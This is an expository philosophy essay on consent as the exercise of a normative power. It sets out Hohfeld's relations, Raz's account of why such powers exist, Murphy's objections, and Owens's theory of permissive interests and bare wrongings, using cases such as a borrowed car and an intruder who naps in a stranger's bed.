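# Consent as the exercise of a normative power

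## What consent changes, and what a normative power is

Consent is an act by which one person releases another from a duty, so that something which would have wronged the first person no longer does. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) begins with a traveller who is about to miss a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. Before the friend agrees, the traveller has a duty to the friend not to take the car, and taking it would wrong the friend. The friend's agreement removes that duty, although the car, the journey and the risk of damage stay the same. Consent works in the same way in surgery, sex and visits to someone's home, where the outward events may be identical with and without it but differ greatly in their moral character. Philosophers sometimes call this permissive consent, to distinguish it from consent to burdens, as when a builder consents to the terms of a contract and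 so takes on new duties.

Many philosophers explain the effect by saying that people have a normative power, which is the ability to create, change or cancel duties, permissions or reasons by an act done for that purpose. The idea is old, but Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, traces the phrase to a 1972 exchange between the legal philosophers Joseph Raz and Neil MacCormick and finds no earlier use. Raz took the lawyers' notion of a legal power, such as the power to make a will, and extended it to morality. In the car case, the owner is the power-holder (the person whose consent the act requires) and the traveller is the addressee (the person to whom the owner gives consent).

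Consent does not always turn a wrong act into a right one, though people often describe it that way. As Renzo points out, taking the car with the owner's consent may still be wrong all things considered, for example, if the trip hardly matters and the owner's family will struggle for days without a car. The traveller may also have promised a sister, after an accident, to give up driving. The owner cannot release the traveller from that promise, because the traveller owes that duty to the sister. If the traveller drives to the airport anyway, the sister, not the owner, has a complaint.

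Even between the two friends, the owner's consent can end only those duties that depend on it, and the traveller may owe the owner others. If the traveller knows that the owner has forgotten a hospital appointment that afternoon, but takes the keys without mentioning it, the traveller treats the owner badly by staying silent, but does not take the car without permission. Philosophers call taking the car "pro tanto permissible", which means permissible as far as this one duty goes. A theory of consent therefore has to explain how one duty, owed to one person, ends because that person says so, rather than whether the action is right overall.

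### Hohfeld's terms

The vocabulary for stating this precisely comes from law. The American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things and drew bad conclusions as a result. In *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1913), he thought the basic legal relations too elementary to define formally, so he arranged them in pairs and explained them through cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars now widely accept the scheme and disagree only over its details.

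Some of the pairs are what Hohfeld called correlatives, meaning a single relation between two people described from each side. For example, the owner's claim-right that the traveller not take the car is the same relation as the traveller's duty to the owner not to take it. If the traveller has no such duty, the traveller has what Hohfeld called a privilege, or permission, and the owner has no claim that the traveller refrain. A power is an ability to change relations of this sort. Its correlative is a liability, which in Hohfeld's sense means only that someone else can change one's position. A liability can be beneficial, as when the traveller is liable to be released from the duty by the owner. A passer-by who tells the traveller to take the car releases nobody, because the passer-by has no power to do so. Hohfeld called this lack of power a disability, and its correlative is the owner's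 immunity against strangers who try to give the car away.

| Hohfeld's term | Before the owner consents | After the owner consents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-right | The owner has a claim that the traveller not take the car | The owner has no such claim against the traveller for this trip, and keeps it against everyone else |
| Duty | The traveller owes the owner a duty not to take it | That duty has lapsed |
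| Privilege (permission) | The traveller has none | The traveller may take the car without wronging the owner by taking it |
| Power | The owner can release the traveller | The owner can withdraw the release |

The power in the last row operates on the relations in the other rows, so Essert (2015), in *Legal Powers in Private Law*, calls it second-order. To show how much depends on it, Essert imagines a legal system with rights and duties but no powers. Everyone would have a right against interference with their person, and nobody could alter this arrangement by agreement. They could not make contracts or acquire property. They could change one another's duties only by rearranging the physical world or committing wrongs. For example, someone who picked up an apple would put others under a duty to leave it alone, because snatching it would interfere with the person holding it. The duty would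 end when that person put the apple down.

### Changing duties without using a power

Essert's apple shows that a person can change what others owe without exercising a power. Hohfeld's account of powers does not exclude such cases. As Essert reports it, one person has a power over another when a change in the second person's legal position results from facts that the first person controls more than anyone else does. Raz objected in 1972 that this definition is far too broad. Someone who moves house gains one set of legal duties and loses another, and whether to move is as much under that person's control as anything is. But moving house is not an exercise of a legal power. Essert's explanation is that the rules stay the same and apply to a changed situation, because the person now lives somewhere else.

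Assault is a harder case because its effect closely resembles that of consent. Hohfeld describes an attacker who puts a victim in fear of bodily harm. The victim ordinarily owes the attacker a duty not to use force, as everyone owes everyone else, but the attack immediately ends that duty to the extent that self-defence requires. The attacker's voluntary act has therefore ended a duty that another person owed them, just as the car owner's did. But nobody would say that the attacker consented to the victim's blow, and an explanation of consent based only on which duties exist before and after the act could not distinguish the two cases.

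Intentionally bringing about a normative change is not always an exercise of a normative power. The owner wanted the duty to lapse and the attacker did not, but that alone does not explain the difference between them. Essert contrasts two ways of getting a guest permission to enter a house. In one, I invite the guest to my own home. In the other, I praise the guest's company to my neighbour until the neighbour issues an invitation. Both times I intend the guest to be permitted to enter, and I succeed. Only the first is an exercise of my power, since in the second the permission comes from the neighbour, whom I have merely influenced.

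When someone exercises a normative power, the change must follow directly from the act, with nobody else's decision in between, but meeting this requirement does not make an act the exercise of a power. Lewinsohn (2024), in *The 'natural unintelligibility' of normative powers*, shows this with examples from the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard. A person who hurts another's feelings has a duty to soothe them, one who misleads another has a duty to correct the mistake, and one who becomes a father has a duty to feed and educate the child. These duties arise without any further decision, yet none of the examples involves the use of a power. Requiring the act to consist of words does not solve the problem. In an example from Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, a stream of gratuitous insults gives the speaker a reason to apologise and the hearer a reason to keep away, but cursing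 is not a normative power.

These cases lack a particular connection between the aim and the effect. The speaker acquires a duty to apologise whether or not they were trying to, whereas the owner releases the traveller only if the owner's act is one of release. An actor who says "take my car" on stage expresses no intention to release anybody, so nobody in the audience gains permission to take it. Essert holds that a person has a legal power when they can change another's position merely by communicating the intention to change it. Chang holds that a person who uses a normative power wills that something be so, and wills that it be so through that very willing. Lewinsohn speaks of changing what is permissible or obligatory by "fiat" or "say-so". These accounts differ on whether the intention has to reach the other person, which matters a good deal for consent, but in all of them the change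 is supposed to come directly from an act whose purpose is to make it.

The connection also explains why a special motive cannot turn just any act into the use of a power. Suppose a family moves across a county line solely to pay less tax. They intend to change their legal duties, and they do, but their tax bill would have fallen just as much if they had moved for the schools. Essert mentions the jurist John Salmond, who defined powers by the agent's intention on the occasion, and credits Raz with seeing that this definition fails in such cases.

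The powers usually grouped with consent have the same feature. A speaker who makes a promise takes on a new duty to the promisee. Promising is therefore roughly the reverse of consent, since it turns a permission into a duty. An officer who gives a soldier an order puts the soldier under a duty to carry it out. A person who forgives gives up a grievance. Chang's example is someone alone on a deathbed who silently forgives an old enemy and so acquires a reason to see that enemy differently. Lewinsohn warns that every item on the standard list may be open to dispute. Forgiveness is an obvious candidate for removal, since some philosophers doubt that a private change of heart belongs with acts addressed to others.

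### How can saying so make it so?

When the owner says "you may take the car", saying so seems to make it true that the traveller may take it, whereas saying that the car is in the garage does not put it there. Prichard acutely felt the difficulty of explaining this in the case of promises, which people make by producing noises or marks on paper that have no moral importance in themselves. David Hume, whose doubts about this influenced much of the later literature, compared the supposed creation of an obligation by an act of will to transubstantiation.

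A legal power is easy to explain because a rule gives the act its effect. People can settle who gets their property after their death because a statute on succession lets them, and as Murphy observes, they have that power whether or not it is good that they do. A dean can suspend students if the university's rules provide for it, even if a faculty committee would do the job better. Friends who lend each other cars may well live under such laws too, but the traveller who took the car without asking would seem to wrong the owner even where no court would hear the case, and the owner's "yes" would seem to remove that wrong. If a moral rule gives the "yes" its effect, no legislature enacted it.

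In *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time*, Laitinen separates three ways in which what a person has reason to do can change. First, physical facts can change, as when boulders block a road and give a driver a reason to find another route. Second, an institution can change, as when a new law closes the road and gives the driver the same reason, provided the law deserves obedience. The third possibility is puzzling, because here a person changes reasons or duties directly, without changing the road or the law. Consent does involve small physical changes, since the speaker's lips move and the air vibrates, but it would be strange if the vibration mattered to another person's duties in the way that a boulder matters to a driver.

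The phrase "normative power" does not supply the missing explanation either. Murphy remarks that, taken loosely, the claim that promises bind because people have a power to bind themselves is no more informative than the claim that natural law requires them to keep promises. The same applies to consent. Saying that the owner has a power identifies what sort of thing happened when the owner agreed, but it does not explain why anyone, whether an owner or a patient, has such a power, or why the owner's power covers this car and not the neighbour's.

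A second question concerns particular acts, and to discuss these philosophers distinguish act-types from act-tokens. An act-type is a kind of act, such as nodding or signing a form. An act-token is one particular performance of it, such as this owner's nod to this traveller at ten past six on a Tuesday morning. A type can have any number of tokens, and a token usually belongs to many types. The owner's nod, for example, is a movement of the head, a reply to a question and, if it succeeds, a lending of the car.

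Tokens of the same type can differ in what they achieve. An owner who nods because the traveller is holding a knife makes the same movement as one who nods out of friendship, but the frightened owner releases nobody. A token is binding when it actually changes what the addressee may or must do. Writing about promises, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart named conditions that a token must meet, such as that the speaker is sane, understands the situation and is free from various kinds of pressure. One could be confident that people have the power to consent and still be unsure whether a signature on a form that the signer never read was binding.

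Explanations of the power itself fall into a few families:

- Interest-based explanations hold that people have the power because having it serves some interest of theirs; Raz's criterion, that it be desirable for people to be able to make such changes if they wish, has led many writers this way.
- Authority-based explanations hold that people have it because each person has the standing to decide about their own body, property and life, whether or not the power benefits them.
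- Triggering explanations hold that consent changes the facts to which an existing conditional reason or permission applies: the traveller was all along permitted to take the car if the owner agreed, and the owner has now agreed.
- Conventionalist explanations hold that the power rests on a convention, a social rule accepted in a group, which gives words and gestures an effect they would otherwise lack.

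## Raz: the power exists because it is good to have it

Raz thought that people have normative powers because it is desirable for them to have them. He came to this view through a disagreement with MacCormick about why a promise binds the person who makes it, which they set out in *Voluntary Obligations and Normative Powers* (MacCormick and Raz 1972). MacCormick thought a promise binds because the speaker has knowingly led someone to rely on them, just as a walker on a cliff who lowers a rope to a swimmer below must hold on to it. The swimmer has stopped running for the path because of the rope, and will drown if the walker lets go. MacCormick therefore thought that promises need no special power.

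Raz replied that inviting reliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for promising. Someone who says, "I'm almost certain to drive to town tomorrow and you'd be wise to count on it, but I promise nothing," invites reliance without promising. Someone else might promise a young man a million pounds on his twenty-first birthday but beg him, for the sake of his character, to live until then as if he had heard no such thing. This is a promise, though it discourages reliance. Raz concluded that promises bind because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves and give others rights if they wish. Consent, similarly, does not depend on reliance. An owner who tells a traveller to take the car immediately releases the traveller from the duty not to take it, before the traveller has changed any plans.

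### From legal powers to moral ones

To extend this beyond promises, Raz needed a general account of what a power is. He started with law and pointed out that Salmond's test, the agent's intention, both admits too much and leaves out people who unintentionally make a contract because they misunderstand what they are signing. He proposed instead that an act exercises a legal power only if the law's reasons for giving it legal effect include the expectation that people will generally perform acts of that type only when they want that effect. This explains why people so often exercise legal powers by signing things. A signature has hardly any other consequences, so people have little reason to sign except to bring about the legal change.

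Raz also argued in the 1972 exchange that a legal power can exist although no rule confers it. His example was the People's Council, which enacted Israel's first law as part of the declaration of independence. In that law the Council granted itself unlimited power to legislate. No earlier law had authorised this, and nobody at the time could have passed one that did. Murphy thinks that a basic constitutional norm, which the legal community simply accepts, can account for such cases. If so, the law contains no precedent for a power that no rule confers, and the argument for moral powers of that kind has to succeed without one.

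Outside the law there may be no legislature or group whose reasons one could consult, so Raz appealed instead to the reasons that justify the norm, meaning the reasons people should follow it. In 1972 he required these reasons to be content-independent, meaning they do not depend on the merits of the particular action. Suppose a father tells his teenage son Jeremy to be home by midnight. If parents have authority in such matters, Jeremy has a reason to be home by then because his father said so, whether or not midnight is a sensible time. Raz also distinguished powers to create norms from powers to regulate how existing norms apply. Lending a car is regulative because the owner does not change the norm against taking other people's cars, only how it applies to one borrower and one trip.

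The content-independence test does not establish what the reason for complying depends on. Raz later dropped it, as Lewinsohn notes. In his new version, from the mid-1970s book *Practical Reason and Norms*, an act exercises a power only if the reason for recognising its effect on norms is that it is desirable to let people affect norms in that way when they want to.

This test separates the car owner from the attacker whose assault frees the victim to hit back. The reason to treat the owner's "yes" as ending the traveller's duty is that it is good for owners to be able to let other people use their cars. The victim may hit back because people need to be able to protect themselves, not because it is good for attackers to be able to license blows against themselves. This is true even if a particular attacker wants to be hit.

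But the test is only a necessary condition. It distinguishes exercises of a power from other acts that we already take to change norms, and it leaves open whether any moral power exists.

### Basic and chained powers

Raz (2019), in *Normative Powers (revised)*, later distinguished basic powers from chained ones. A chained power comes from the use of another power. Suppose the owner goes abroad and leaves a sister to decide who may borrow the car. The sister can now release the traveller from the duty not to take it, because the owner used her own power to give the sister this one. A dean's power to suspend students is likewise chained to the power of whoever made the university's rules. Such chains must start with basic powers, which nobody conferred. A patient's power to permit an operation is a plausible example.

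A chained power may exist even if it would be better if it did not. The sister may lend the car to anyone who asks, but she has the power to lend it because the owner gave it to her. The remaining question is why owners can delegate. A basic power cannot be explained by an earlier grant. Raz's paper is largely about how powers relate to the values that explain and justify them, and those values have the most to explain in the case of basic powers.

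### What a person does in consenting

Raz had meanwhile defined the act of consenting in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An online note, *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, sets his definition beside a narrower one by the political philosopher A. John Simmons. For Raz, a person consents by doing something, or by failing to do something, in the belief that:

1. it will change another person's normative situation, that is, what the other may or must do;
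2. it will do so because the person acts with this belief;
3. observers will understand it as behaviour of this kind.

Suppose the traveller asks for the car and the owner hands over the keys. The owner believes that the traveller may now take the car, which was forbidden before. The first clause requires this belief, but the belief is not enough for consent. An attacker who knows the law of self-defence also believes that the attack changes what the victim may do. The second clause excludes the attacker, who believes that the victim may hit back because of the danger, and that the victim would be just as free to do so if the attacker had never heard of self-defence.

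The owner believes that the traveller may take the car because the owner slid the keys across the table on the understanding that this would permit it. Sliding them over only to make room for a plate would change nobody's duties. The owner also expects the traveller to recognise what the gesture means, which satisfies the third clause. An owner who silently resolved to lend the car and left the keys in a drawer would have no such expectation. Because the clause concerns what the owner believes, the owner has still consented by this definition if the traveller was looking at a phone and missed the gesture, as long as the owner thought the traveller was watching.

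The second clause looks circular, because the owner's belief is partly about the effect of that same belief. Similarly, at an auction that counts a raised hand only if it is meant as a bid, a bidder believes that raising a hand counts because they mean it as a bid. The circle is harmless there because the auction's rules make the belief true. Consent without social rules needs something else to make the owner's belief true, and for Raz this is the desirability of the power. (Lewinsohn denies that a rational and informed person could perform such an act at all without a convention.) Meeting the definition is not enough to make the belief true. A house guest who mistakes the car outside for their own and tells the traveller to take it satisfies all three clauses but releases nobody.

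Simmons had limited consent to giving others a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. Raz's definition also covers consent to burdens, and it requires only beliefs, so the person may act for another purpose. Raz imagines a visitor who reads a notice saying that everyone who enters a park must obey its rules, and who then walks in to enjoy the afternoon. The visitor consents because they know that entering will give them duties, even though that is not why they enter. Raz therefore treats promising as a special case of consent, in which the person acts in order to take on an obligation.

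The park example fits badly with Raz's account of powers. People walk past notices into parks mainly because they want to be in the park, but on his account legal powers involve acts that people normally perform only for their normative effect. The example also fits badly with his later test. If the rules bind the visitor, the likely reason is that parks need rules, and it would be odd to say that visitors benefit from being able to bind themselves by walking through a gate. Raz's definition of consent thus seems to include acts that his own tests would not count as exercises of a power. The owner's gesture with the keys doesn't raise this problem, because its only point at that moment is to let the traveller take the car.

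### Why foolish consent can bind

In the late paper, Raz distinguished what justifies the existence of a power from what justifies its use. Lending the car when the owner's family badly needs it is a poor use of the power, but it still releases the traveller. If the owner's "yes" worked only when it was wise, whoever judged its wisdom would decide who drives the car, not the owner. The traveller would also have to look into the family's plans before knowing whether the "yes" had changed anything.

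Raz had already pointed out in his reply to MacCormick that the use of a legal power can be effective even when the law forbids it. As he described Israeli law in 1972, Jews and Muslims had the power to contract valid polygamous marriages, although doing so was a crime. In many countries a thief had the power to sell stolen goods in the open market but no right to do so.

The theory still has to explain why it is good to be able to consent. Witmer-Rich (2011), in *It's Good to be Autonomous*, contrasts three answers from writers on the criminal law. John Stuart Mill thought that consent matters because people are the best judges of their own interests, and Joel Feinberg thought that it matters because each person is sovereign over their own life. Raz thought that society values autonomy because it is part of a person's well-being. If Mill were right, evidence that someone had judged very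 badly would weaken their consent. On Raz's view, the owner who lends the car unwisely has still gained something, since running one's own affairs is part of living well. But a bad enough choice might still reduce a person's well-being by more than making it themselves adds. Raz would then have to explain why consent to grave and pointless harm is binding, or accept that it is not.

Raz's test also depends on how broadly the power is described. It is good to be able to lend one's car, but there is little value in being able to lend it to a drunk friend, or on the one morning when a child has to get to hospital. If each of these were a separate power, the test would rule out the foolish uses and leave only the sensible ones. Raz therefore needs a reason to assess the broad power as a whole. An obvious reason is that people must be able to tell from a "yes" whether they may go ahead, which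 they could not do if the answer depended on details of the speaker's life. But this reason has less force when the friend knows those details. The theory therefore allows foolish consent to be binding, but does not clearly distinguish unwise uses of the power from cases where the person lacks the power.

### Murphy's objection: who enacted the power?

In the most contentious remark of the late paper, Raz says that his definition identifies powers by what justifies them, "taking their justification to be sufficient for their existence". Murphy calls this an extraordinary step and finds no argument for it. When the rules of a practice create a power, those rules establish that it exists, and desirability only distinguishes exercises of the power from other acts with normative effects. When there are no rules, Raz also relies on desirability to establish that the power exists. Murphy suspects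 that Raz saw no gap between a power's being justified and its existing because he did not believe that legal and moral obligations were two different kinds. Raz thought a fully justified legal duty was simply a duty, and he may have thought the same about powers.

Murphy thinks that inferring the power's existence from its value treats morality as a kind of legislation, as if people have the power to promise because a sensible moral legislator would give it to them. In an actual parliament, a bill's benefits are a reason to vote for it, but it does not become law until parliament passes it. Murphy finds the same pattern in the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who argued that keeping promises is part of natural law because people need some way of binding themselves. Hume agreed that people need this but thought that nothing met the need until they had established a convention.

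The American legal philosopher Donald Regan made a similar complaint in 1989, accusing Raz of arguing that something is so because it would be good if it were. Raz conceded that this form of argument may be invalid in general but defended a restricted version. He argued that if people had a duty to give to charity, they would give, and since it is good that they should give, they have the duty, other things being equal. Murphy replies that a duty does not cause anyone to give. People may give because they believe they have a duty, and they can believe this whether or not it is true. Even if everyone recognised the duty and acted on it, that would show only that it would be good if the duty existed.

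Murphy thinks that rule-consequentialists make the same mistake, though the argument's resemblance to well-known moral theories like theirs may make it seem respectable. Rule-consequentialists hold that people's duties are given by the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. A legislator can reasonably ask what would happen if everyone complied with a rule, since the state will enforce it. But someone deciding how to act cannot bring about general compliance, and being the only one to follow the best rule may be useless or even harmful. Murphy makes the same criticism of contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that wrong acts are those forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, insofar as its defenders appeal to the benefits of general compliance.

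Murphy uses an example of two farmers to test whether an argument for the power to promise could avoid such appeals. On Sunday, Bert and Kurt agree that Kurt will help with Bert's harvest on Monday and Bert will help with Kurt's on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him instead, and he calls the deal off. Bert has neither made other arrangements nor missed a chance to make any, so he is no worse off than he was that morning, and Kurt saves a day's work. Murphy sees no sense in which it is desirable for both of them that Kurt be bound. The advantages of promising appear only when one considers a whole society of people who make and keep promises. Murphy conjectures that the same is true of every supposed natural power, though he admits he cannot prove it.

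He also considers whether having a certain moral status is good in itself. Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel have argued that people are better off for being inviolable, meaning that others may not kill or harm them even for a good cause, and that this supports the view that they are inviolable. Nagel grants that such reasoning is usually bad, since nobody can prove there is an afterlife by showing that it would be welcome, but he thinks it may be sound in ethics. Murphy doubts that this is the best way to understand the case. If inviolable creatures made the world better, it would be better still to have inviolable trees and, in an example he takes from Kamm, inviolable cardboard boxes. People find the claim plausible for human beings because they already think human beings are inviolable.

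### How far the objection reaches consent

When one considers only the people involved, the power to consent is easier to defend as desirable than the power to promise, which is Murphy's main example. Imagine the last two people alive. One has a deep splinter between the shoulder blades and wants the other to cut it out. If the patient could not release the helper from the duty not to cut into the patient's back, the patient would have to keep the splinter or the helper would have to wrong the patient by removing it. It is better for both that the patient can release the helper, and this benefit doesn't depend on any general practice. Murphy's conjecture that a power's desirability appears only at the level of society therefore looks false of consent.

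Murphy argues instead that consent need not be a normative power at all. A right over one's body, he argues, just is a right to decide who touches it, so it is a mistake to start with a flat prohibition on touching and then add a useful power to lift it. If so, the helper never had a duty to leave the splinter alone when the patient wanted it out. This removes Raz's step, but one can still ask why rights over the body leave the decision to the person whose body it is. Not every right does so. Many people think that nobody can waive the right not to be enslaved. A follower of Raz could explain the difference by saying that it is good to be able to consent to being touched but not to being enslaved.

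That answer is again open to the more basic half of Murphy's objection. It may well be good for both people if the patient has the power to release the helper, but it does not obviously follow that the patient has that power.

### A reply from Raz's view of value

Raz's defence of the step in his reply to Regan was weak, but his general theory of reasons supports it better. In *Reason, Reasons and Normativity*, he holds that whatever is normative is so because it provides reasons or partly consists of them. According to a 2003 review of his book *Engaging Reason*, he thinks valuable features of the world give reasons to those who can engage with them. A good novel, for instance, gives people a reason to read it, and nobody has to enact that reason.

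A follower of Raz could therefore say that Murphy is looking for a fact that does not exist, one separate from the reasons in favour of the power. A statute does depend on such a fact, because it exists only if a legislature passed it. But suppose that the value of people's deciding what happens to their bodies gives everyone sufficient reason to treat consent as ending the duty. Then people have the power to consent, because having it consists only in this. The argument would infer reasons from a value, as we do when we say that a book is worth reading, whereas the argument about the afterlife infers a fact about the universe from a wish.

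This reply deals with the imaginary legislator, but it does not yet justify Raz's step. A good novel gives people a reason to read it. If a novel about some forgotten war would be good, a writer has a reason to write it, but nobody has a reason to read it while it doesn't exist. Similarly, if it would be good for people to have a power, they have a reason to set up a practice that provides it. Hume could accept all of this. To reach Raz's conclusion, a follower needs a value already present between the two people before anyone assumes the power exists.

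One such value might come from an existing culture. In his 2019 paper, Raz connects the way powers depend on the reasons that justify them with the view that values depend on human nature and culture. In a society that has long treated a "yes" as a release, having the final say over one's own body may already be part of living well. But this makes the power depend on a practice, which Raz had wanted to avoid. Murphy considers a proposal of this kind and agrees that a good practice gives people reason to support it, but he denies that its goodness makes its rules moral rules.

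The splinter case suggests a value that does not depend on a social practice. The patient has an interest in deciding what happens to their back. A helper who cut it against the patient's will would damage that interest, but one who cut it at the patient's request would not. Murphy accepts arguments of this form. He thinks the walker on the cliff has a duty to hold the rope because of the swimmer's interest in not falling, and he contrasts this with arguing that the swimmer would benefit from having a right. If the patient's interest in control works the same way, it can explain why the helper may cut with the patient's agreement but not without it.

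But this may not explain a normative power in Raz's sense. The patient's interest in control supports a duty not to cut unless the patient agrees. When the patient agrees, the duty no longer forbids the cut, and we can explain this without mentioning the value of being able to change duties. This is close to the triggering explanation, on which consent meets the condition of a permission that already existed. A follower of Raz could reply that people also have an interest in changing others' duties directly, just by saying so. That would be an interest in a genuine normative power, but concluding from it that people have the power is the step Murphy rejects.

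The reply therefore answers the charge that Raz treats morality as legislation, at least for consent, but it does not show that a power exists just because it is desirable. Others have doubted, for different reasons, that values could make a power exist. Chang thinks that values cannot explain how the will creates reasons, and *Who believes in robust normative powers* (2026) proposes that people will believe in such powers only if they are willing to treat moral rights and obligations as basic. Raz explained rights and obligations by reasons, and reasons by values, so he could not treat rights and obligations as basic without giving up the order of explanation on which his account of powers rests.

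## Owens: an interest in being wronged unless we say otherwise

Many philosophers think that people's duties to one another rest on their interests. If so, an act that damages nobody's interests should wrong nobody. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein described an apparent counterexample. While you are at the office, an intruder lets himself into your home without damaging the lock and naps in your bed. He wears a hairnet and hypoallergenic, lint-free pyjamas, weighs too little to wear out the mattress and leaves everything clean. He does you no harm in any ordinary sense, yet most people think he wrongs you.

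Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, uses the case to test the philosopher David Owens's theory of consent. Owens calls the view that an act wrongs someone because it goes against one of their interests the "injury hypothesis". It implies that every wrong involves a setback to someone's interests, though a setback can occur without a wrong, as when a baker loses customers to a better bakery. The intruder's nap is apparently a wrong that sets back no one's interests.

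Harmless wrongs can involve the body too. In *Informed Consent* (2008), Archard considers someone who takes a mouth swab from another person without consent. He denies that this act in itself violates autonomy, because he thinks autonomy requires respect only for critical life choices. He concludes that it is wrong because it is a bodily trespass.

One reply is that intruders usually do cause damage or distress, so people rightly condemn all of them. But Healey (2016), in *The Power of Consent*, points out that our judgement is unlikely to change if the intruder can be confident of causing neither. A better reply is that you have an interest in deciding who enters your home, and the intruder defeats it even if nothing else in your life changes. Healey has some sympathy with this, but suspects that people would think the intruder's nap wrong whether or not they could find such an interest.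 Owens has a further reason to resist the reply, because he thinks an act can wrong people even when it is exactly what they want to happen.

### How can words end a duty that rests on interests?

Owens raises another difficulty for interest-based duties in *Does a promise transfer a right?* (2014). In a passage that Healey quotes, Owens supposes that a person has a natural right to control their own body because life goes better with that control. He calls whatever grounds the right its Foundation, and argues that the person can lose the right only if the Foundation changes. When a patient says "you may operate", their interest in controlling their body is as strong as before and the incision will be just as deep, so it is hard to see how the words could end the surgeon's duty. Owens credits the point to Hume, who found consent as mysterious as promises.

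Even if Raz could answer Murphy, and everyone accepted that patients have the power to consent, Owens would still ask how a declaration can affect a duty without changing the reasons for that duty.

A change of mind is less puzzling. A patient who decides to have the operation acquires an interest in its going ahead, so the surgeon who performs it furthers the patient's plans. But then the decision changes the Foundation, and the patient's announcement only informs the surgeon. People's need for some way of letting others operate on them or borrow their cars doesn't explain why the announcement matters, because, as Healey says, following Owens, a private choice might meet that need just as well.

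A defender of interests could reply, as in the splinter case, that the duty was conditional from the start, so permission ends the prohibition without changing the interest. Healey also rejects Owens's assumption that a person can waive a right only by altering its foundation. But Owens can still ask why the condition should be a declaration if what matters to the patient is getting the treatment they want.

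### Permissive interests and bare wrongings

Owens answers that the wrong consent removes never depended on the patient's interest in controlling events. He sets this out in *The possibility of consent* (2011) and chapter 7 of *Shaping the normative landscape* (2012). For Owens, something is in a person's interest if it makes their life go better. Familiar examples are food, pleasure and control over one's surroundings, which we can describe without mentioning rights, duties or blame. He thinks people also have normative interests, in things like rights and duties, and that these are not merely means to food, pleasure or control. For instance, someone may have an interest in whether it would be appropriate to blame a disloyal friend.

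The normative interest behind consent is what Owens calls a permissive interest, an interest in certain acts wronging us unless we declare otherwise. In one of his examples, which Parmigiani (2020) retells in *Los intereses “permisivos” y el poder (moral) del consentimiento*, a speaker at a conference with parallel sessions announces the topic so that anyone who has come to the wrong room can leave. The announcement serves the speaker's interest in settling whether leaving would be an offence, even though the speaker may well hope that everyone stays.

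Applied to the intruder, the explanation has four steps:

1. It is good for people that others wrong them by using their beds, unless they have given permission.
2. Their society has a convention of treating such use as a wrong, and the convention serves this interest.
3. Because of the interest and the convention together, someone who uses a bed without permission wrongs its owner, even if the owner suffers no damage.
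4. When the owner tells a guest to sleep there, the guest's doing so is no longer a wrong, because it would have been one only in the absence of such a declaration.

The puzzle about the Foundation does not arise for this wrong, because the wrong does not depend on the owner's interest in privacy or clean sheets, and so the owner's words need not alter those interests. Owens calls this kind of wrong a bare wronging, meaning an act that wrongs someone without going against any interest of theirs. The intruder does not set back even the owner's permissive interest, because that is an interest in the nap's being a wrong, which it is.

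Broken promises can be bare wrongings too. Bennett (2015), in *A Review of David Owens, Shaping the Normative Landscape*, repeats the story of the anthropologist Maklay, who promises a Malay man not to photograph him because the man fears for his soul. Maklay then photographs him while he sleeps, and nobody ever finds out. Bennett quotes Owens's description of normative powers as "machines for manufacturing bare wrongings".

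Owens requires a convention, whereas Raz took a power's justification to be sufficient for its existence. Even if people would benefit from unpermitted naps being wrong, Owens thinks the naps would be wrong only if people were also in the habit of recognising them as wrong. This partly answers Murphy's question about who enacted the power, but not his doubt that a practice's goodness makes its rules moral rules. Owens may be aiming for less than Murphy requires. On Bennett's reading, Owens wants to make it intelligible that people take bare wrongings seriously, which would be only a first step towards showing that they are right to do so.

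### Consenting and choosing

Owens defines consent as intentionally communicating the intention to make it the case, by that very communication, that an act does not wrong you. Choosing an act means intending that it happen, which a person can do without telling anyone. People usually do both at once, so the difference is easy to overlook. But a host may invite people to a party out of politeness while hoping that they stay away. A more devious host invites them because they would refuse this invitation but accept one from the host's partner. In both cases the host permits the guests to come without choosing that they come.

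In the opposite case, the host's partner can hardly stand his friend Kate. The host tells Kate that he would love her to come to the party but will leave it to his partner to invite her. If Kate comes without waiting for the invitation, the host gets what he wanted, but Owens thinks she still wrongs him. If Owens is right, the wrong of coming uninvited cannot be that it frustrates the host's control over who comes. This is Owens's best reason for denying that an intruder wrongs you by defeating your interest in deciding who enters your home.

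| Who comes to the party | Does the host want them to come? | Has the host permitted it? | Owens's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A welcome guest | Yes | Yes | No wrong |
| A guest invited out of politeness | No | Yes | No bare wronging, though the visit may go against the host's other interests |
| Kate, without an invitation | Yes | No | A bare wronging |
| A gatecrasher | No | No | A bare wronging, and possibly a further wrong because of what the host suffers |

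Parmigiani is not convinced that Kate's visit is a bare wronging. The host also wants to avoid offending his partner, and perhaps to save their summer holiday, and Kate's arrival threatens both. Owens could reply by changing the story so that the partner is abroad and will never hear of the visit. Kate would then threaten neither, but she would still have come uninvited. That may wrong the host, or it may only be bad manners. I am much less sure that it wrongs him than that the intruder wrongs you.

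Owens draws the same distinction for sex. He uses an example from the legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute, an imagined rape in which the victim suffers no harm. He argues that the primary wrong of rape is sex without consent, and that the harm it normally causes adds further grave wrongs. He therefore accepts that it is still rape to go ahead when someone has explicitly refused sex but inwardly intends that it take place. This verdict is plausible, since an unspoken wish does not remove a refusal's authority.

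The account has more trouble when people show what they want without formally permitting it. In his thesis, Healey observes that a footballer who runs onto the pitch in kit and calls for the ball makes it permissible for opponents to tackle. The player communicates a choice to play, but need not be trying to change what anyone is permitted to do. Healey thinks sex between willing partners is often like this. They make their willingness plain by what they say and do, without doing anything in order to release each other from a duty. If people have a permissive interest in sex being a wrong unless they declare otherwise, these couples wrong each other, which is hard to believe.

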